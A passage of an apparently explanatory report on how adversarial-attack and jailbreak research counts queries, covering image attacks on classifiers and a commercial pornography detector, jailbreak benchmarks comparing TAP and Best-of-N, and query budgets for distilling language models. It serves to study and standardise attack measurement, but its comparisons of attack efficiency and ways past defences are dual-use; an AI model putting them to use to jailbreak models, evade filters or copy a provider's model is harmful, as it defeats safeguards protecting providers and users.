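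There is good evidence that some organisations will make enormous numbers of queries when the result is valuable enough. In the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026, the operators linked to Alibaba allegedly made over 151 million exchanges with Claude. Training data is reusable, and a blurred logo cannot serve the same purpose. At the cost per exchange in the earlier GPT-5 example, the fees would have been about $940,000, and a method that needed a tenth as many exchanges would have saved about $850,000.

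## How papers and benchmarks count queries

Every cost estimate above starts from a published query count, but researchers count queries in different ways. Some average over successful attacks only. Researchers usually start counting when the attack on a particular image begins, so they leave out any queries the attacker made to prepare. Choices like these can change a result by more than a new method improves it.

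### The usual measures

The most common figure is the mean or median number of queries per adversarial example. The two can differ widely because a few hard images may take far more queries than the rest, raising the mean but hardly affecting the median. Easy images pull the median down. In one test in *SoK*, an untargeted attack that began with random noise fooled the model on about 35% of the images with its first query, before receiving any feedback. Such an attack reaches its median after succeeding on only another 15% of the images.

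Many papers also report the success rate at budget B. If a paper plots this rate for every budget up to the maximum, readers can look up the rate at the budget that suits their case.

For label-only attacks, researchers often report how much the altered image still differs from the original after a given number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, plots this difference as the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values. The success rate in that plot is 100% throughout because the attack always has a misclassified image, and further queries only bring that image closer to the original.

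A median distance also implies a success rate. If the median change falls to a given limit after $N$ queries, half the images have reached that limit, so the success rate at budget $N$ is 50%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS needed 328 queries to reduce the median change to 8/255. An attacker who gave up on each image after 328 queries would fail on half of them and make up to 656 queries per success, twice the number in the price tables above. An attacker who never gave up would pay for the mean number of queries per image, which can't be calculated from the median.

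### Averages over successes

Suppose that an attack on 100 images has a cap of 10,000 queries per image. It succeeds on 50 images after 1,000 queries on average and fails on the other 50. A paper that averages over successes will report 1,000 queries. But the failures took another 500,000 queries, so the 50 successes cost 550,000 in total, or 11,000 each. With a success rate $s$, a mean of $m$ queries over the successes and a cap of $B$, the number of queries per success is

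$$m + B\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

An average over successes can even rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose that a better attack succeeds on the same 50 images just as quickly, and also on 25 of the harder ones after 6,000 queries each:

| | First attack | Better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 1,000 | 2,667 |
| Mean queries, failures counted at the cap | 5,500 | 4,500 |
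| Queries per success | 11,000 | 6,000 |

The better attack needs little more than half as many queries per success, but its mean over successes is 2.7 times as high.

The gap can be large in real experiments too. In the CIFAR-10 test by Suya, Evans and Tian described above, AutoZOOM averaged about 1,000 queries on the pictures where it succeeded and 4,263 on all pictures. Its total queries, including those from failed attacks, came to about 6,700 per success.

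Part of the cost per success depends on the cap, which the researcher chooses. If all 50 successes of the first attack came within 2,000 queries, an attacker who stopped there would make 3,000 queries per success instead of 11,000. Finding the best cap takes the whole curve of success rates. If $S(b)$ is the success rate at budget $b$, the number of queries per success with a cap of $B$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{b=0}^{B-1} \bigl(1 - S(b)\bigr)}{S(B)}$$

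The sum adds the share of images that still need another query at each step. A reader with the curve can therefore work out how many queries an attack would use under any cap, which isn't possible from a mean and a single success rate.

### Budgets in benchmarks and surveys

Zheng and colleagues report the mean and median query counts and the success rate for each of 29 query-based attacks. They count an untargeted label-only attack as a failure if it takes more than 10,000 queries. Their ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one from each class. When they repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000, the averages hardly changed, although the counts for individual images varied a lot. A set of that size is large enough to compare methods, but the average is a poor predictor of how many queries an attacker will need for one particular image.

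Zheng and colleagues compare how hard models are to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. This ratio equals the number of queries per success if the mean counts every failure at the cap (5,500 / 0.5 = 11,000 for the first attack above). If the mean covers only successes, the ratio for that attack is 2,000, which is far too low. Their formula for the five random sets seems to include failures, since it averages over all 1,000 images.

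One plot of queries per image omits images on which a label-only attack couldn't start, but records such images as zero queries for score-based attacks. Including those zeros in a mean would make an attack appear to need fewer queries than it does. If 200 of 1,000 images were recorded as zero and the other 800 averaged 500 queries, the mean would be 400.

*SoK* takes the query limits for its experiments from the papers that introduced each attack. They range from 1,000 for a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation to 100,000 for targeted attacks on a model that returns its top class and score, with 10,000 for RayS. Bayesian optimisation chooses each query using a statistical model of all the earlier answers, which becomes very slow and uses a great deal of memory as the answers accumulate. The lowest limit therefore has little to do with what a provider charges or allows. The Bayesian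 attack succeeded more often than RayS within 1,000 queries, but RayS did much better when both had the same computing time on the attacker's machine.

RobustBench, another well-known benchmark, compares defences by how well models withstand attacks, so an attacker can't use its rankings to find the method that needs the fewest queries.

*SoK* covers 164 attacks published between 2014 and 2023, and Zheng and colleagues cover methods from 2017 to 2023, so neither covers recent label-only methods such as the one Yuan and colleagues published in 2026.

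A "query" can also be a step computed on the attacker's own machine. For attacks through a surrogate, Zheng and colleagues use "query number budget" for the number of steps the attacker computes on the surrogate. These steps send nothing to the target, so this budget is not comparable to the 10,000 queries that a label-only attack is allowed to send to someone else's service.

### Queries outside the count

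The methods that Zheng and colleagues rank highest, CISA for labels and MCG for scores, both use a surrogate. Most competing methods don't, so part of their lead comes from extra information. The *SoK* experiment mentioned earlier separates the effect of the surrogates from that of the attack method. Square Attack, which normally works without a surrogate, averaged 2,317 queries. ODS-RGF, a later method that used four surrogates, averaged 1,242, which seemed to be an improvement of almost half. But when Square Attack started from examples made on the same four surrogates, it averaged 117, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's count.

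An attacker needs no queries to download a ready-made surrogate, but can need many to make one by copying the target. According to *SoK*, one copying method uses at least 4 million queries for CIFAR-10 models. If the copy saved 2,200 queries per image, as ready-made surrogates did for Square Attack, the attacker would have to attack about 1,800 images before the savings matched the queries used for copying. A paper that counts queries only from the start of each attack would omit those 4 million.

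Tuning can take many queries too. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) attack text classifiers that return only a label. They run three existing attacks in a fixed order under one query budget, and they rightly count the queries of failed attacks towards it. But they chose the three attacks and their order by testing combinations from a pool of seven on a local model, with 100 sample texts for each combination. This tuning used no target queries, so the budget doesn't include it. An attacker without a suitable local model would have to test the combinations on the target, using up to 100 full budgets for each.

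A label-only attack also needs a misclassified image to start from. For a targeted attack, this is normally an image that the model already assigns to the target class. A researcher can take one from the test set, but someone attacking an unfamiliar service may have to use queries to find one. If a paper leaves out the images for which this search fails, its average omits some of the attacker's failures.

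Some published counts include queries that nobody made. For the stealthy ℓ2 attacks described earlier, Debenedetti and colleagues ran two-stage searches and calculated from the results how many queries full line searches would have needed. The totals above a million are therefore estimates. The shortcut is reasonable, since running the full searches on 500 images could have taken hundreds of millions of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also recommend reporting flagged queries alongside the total, so that readers can apply their own cost ratio.

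### From the laboratory to a deployed service

Laboratory attacks often search in finer steps than an 8-bit image can express. Such an image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. By default, RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary to within 0.001, about four times finer. Debenedetti and colleagues had to coarsen this to 1/255 for their test on a commercial detector.

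Coarser steps shorten each binary search from about ten queries to eight, but the attacker learns less from each one. With steps of 0.001, RayS can distinguish 31 distances up to 8/255, and with steps of 1/255 only eight. At a distance of 8/255, the smallest improvement the coarser version can detect is one eighth, so it would discard a direction that was 5% better. Similarly, some attacks estimate a gradient by adding faint noise. If the noise changes every value by less than half a step, rounding restores the original image and the attacker learns nothing new from the query.

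Query counts also depend on the target model. Many of the counts in the earlier sections come from attacks on ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and VGG-19, another older design, were easier to attack than the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, which took more queries per unit of success for most methods. Attacking a service that runs a newer model may therefore take more queries than the ResNet-50 counts suggest.

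Commercial services often return scores for only their top few classes, but only one of the 164 attacks in *SoK* was designed for that case. Results from attacks designed for full scores are a poor predictor of how well attacks work with fewer scores. At 10,000 queries, the best targeted attack with full scores succeeded on nearly every image, while the best label-only attack, which uses no scores, succeeded on 20%. When *SoK* adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, a label-only attack still did better at most query budgets.

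Direct tests on paid services would settle some of these doubts, but most have been very small. Label-only attacks on commercial systems had typically been tried on three to five pictures before Debenedetti and colleagues tested 200. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only 55%. With 200 pictures, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The larger tests also tend to use attacks that need few queries, such as RayS and the surrogate attack on Google Cloud Vision. The evidence from real services is therefore weakest for the attacks that need the most queries, whose cost matters most.

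### Equal budgets for attacks on language models

Research on jailbreaks also compares attacks with unequal query budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran them against ten language models, using the same harmful requests and the same model to judge the answers. But each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so some could make many more queries than others.

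Small details of a rebuilt attack can change the result. The average success rate that Fang and colleagues measured was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, but individual attacks differed from their published rates by an average of 5.7 points, some higher and some lower. One attack's rate rose from 68% to 88%, which they attribute partly to stronger retries. If those retries went to the target, they added queries that a success rate alone wouldn't show.

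*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) gave 11 attacks the same limit on target calls, which are queries to the model under attack. Every answer counts as one call, even if several arrive in a batch. Counting stops at the first success, and a failed attempt counts as the full budget, so the average doesn't have the bias described above. Many jailbreaks use a second language model to write or improve prompts, and *Fair ASR* counts calls to that model separately.

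The next table compares two of the attacks, both run against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests. TAP uses a second model to refine its prompts, while Best-of-N tries random variations of a single prompt. The last row is the average number of calls divided by the success rate at 100 calls.

| | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 5 target calls | 60.5% | 43.5% |
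| Success rate at 100 target calls | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Average target calls, with a limit of 100 | 16.2 | 27.4 |
| Target calls per success | 17.7 | 28.5 |

TAP is well ahead at 5 calls and slightly behind at 100, so testing only one of these budgets would mislead readers about the other. Even at 100 calls, TAP needs fewer target calls per success, so Best-of-N is better only for an attacker who wants as many successes as possible or has no second model. The ranking also depends on the target. Against GPT-4o, TAP still led at 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%.

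The protocol also has gaps. Three of the 11 attacks use between five and eight fixed templates and end when those run out, so He and colleagues report their success rate after the last template and give no average number of calls. The templates come from earlier papers, so the count leaves out any queries that their designers made while developing them. Query counts for image attacks leave out tuning in the same way. This omission favours attacks that are fully prepared in advance.

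### A single computing figure or separate counts

Some researchers count all the computing that a jailbreak uses, including that of the target, the attacker's own model and the judge, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. He et al. object that outsiders can't know how many FLOPs a closed commercial model uses, and that a single total combines resources that aren't interchangeable. Only calls to the target count against its rate limits or put the attacker's account at risk, and two attacks with the same total can make very different numbers of these calls.

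There is also a good case for a single figure, which He and colleagues accept is useful for measuring total computation. A count of target calls leaves out work done on the attacker's own machines, including running large surrogates and long searches. In the attack on image-reading models described earlier, GPU time cost more than the query fees. FLOPs also rise with the length of an answer, while a call counts as one whether the answer has ten words or a thousand. If the attacker also runs the target model, as researchers often do, no provider limits the calls, and total computation is a sensible measure of cost.

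*SoK* recommends reporting the running time of the attacker's own computations alongside the query count. Anyone can measure this time without knowing how the target works, and accounting for it can change which attack looks best. After an equal number of steps on a surrogate, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both attacks had the same amount of time. Running times depend on the hardware, so they are comparable only if a paper tests all the attacks on the same machine.

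For an attack on a hosted model, target calls are the better starting point, because they determine fees, waiting time and exposure. But a language model's bill also depends on length in tokens, as in the earlier GPT-5 example. Fair-ASR's measures don't include length, and published figures for tokens per query in attacks are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues' audit of resellers recorded how much token counts varied, but for mathematics problems rather than attacks. The figures shouldn't be difficult to collect, since the software that Fang and colleagues built already saves the cost and a full record of each run.

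### Query and data budgets for distillation

A single query budget is also too simple for distillation. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose describing the attacker by three things:

- **Query budget ($Q$):** the total number of calls to the target.
- **Data budget ($D$):** the number of different prompts available to the attacker.
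- **Interface profile ($P$):** what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back.

If the call budget $Q$ is larger than the prompt budget $D$, the attacker can send the same prompt several times, such as when the first answer was wrong. If $Q$ is smaller, the attacker must leave some prompts unused. Another call costs a fee, whereas another good prompt takes work to write or find. The interface also changes over time. Many providers used to return token probabilities and have since restricted them, and some now return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

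Most tests of defences against distillation have assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues re-examined one such defence, antidistillation sampling, which alters the model's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training. They kept the original budget of one query for each of 5,231 mathematics problems but cleaned up the collected answers before training. This made the copied model considerably more accurate than the original test had reported, so the query budget alone didn't determine how well the defence worked.

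Libon and colleagues treat all the attacker's own computing as free, on the grounds that a provider can control access to its model but not what happens to the answers afterwards. This assumption is cautious for testing a defence, because it avoids underestimating the attacker, but poor for estimating the cost of distillation, because it leaves out training the new model, which can be expensive.

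Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. That figure gives only the total number of queries, $Q$. The exchanges' usefulness as training data also depends on the number of distinct prompts, $D$, because a million different prompts normally teach a model more than a thousand prompts repeated a thousand times each.

### A minimal report

A short table could give readers most of what they need to estimate the cost of an attack. The table below covers the original RayS attack on the commercial pornography detector, using results from Debenedetti and colleagues. The success rate follows from the median, as explained above, and the queries per success assume that the attacker gives up on a picture after 225 queries. The number of rounds follows from the fact that each RayS query depends on the answer to the one before.

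| Item | RayS on a commercial detector |
|---|---|
| Information used from each answer | Whether the grade is 4 or 5 (flagged) or lower |
| Goal | A grade below 4 |
| Largest change allowed | 32/255 in any colour value |
| Smallest search step | 1/255, to suit 8-bit images |
| Pictures attempted | 200 |
| Success rate at budget B | About 50% at 225 queries |
| Queries per success, including failures | Between 225 and 450 |
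| Flagged queries at that budget | 172 |
| Rounds | About 225 |
| Surrogate | None |
| Calls to other models during the attack | None |
| Tokens per query | Not applicable to images |
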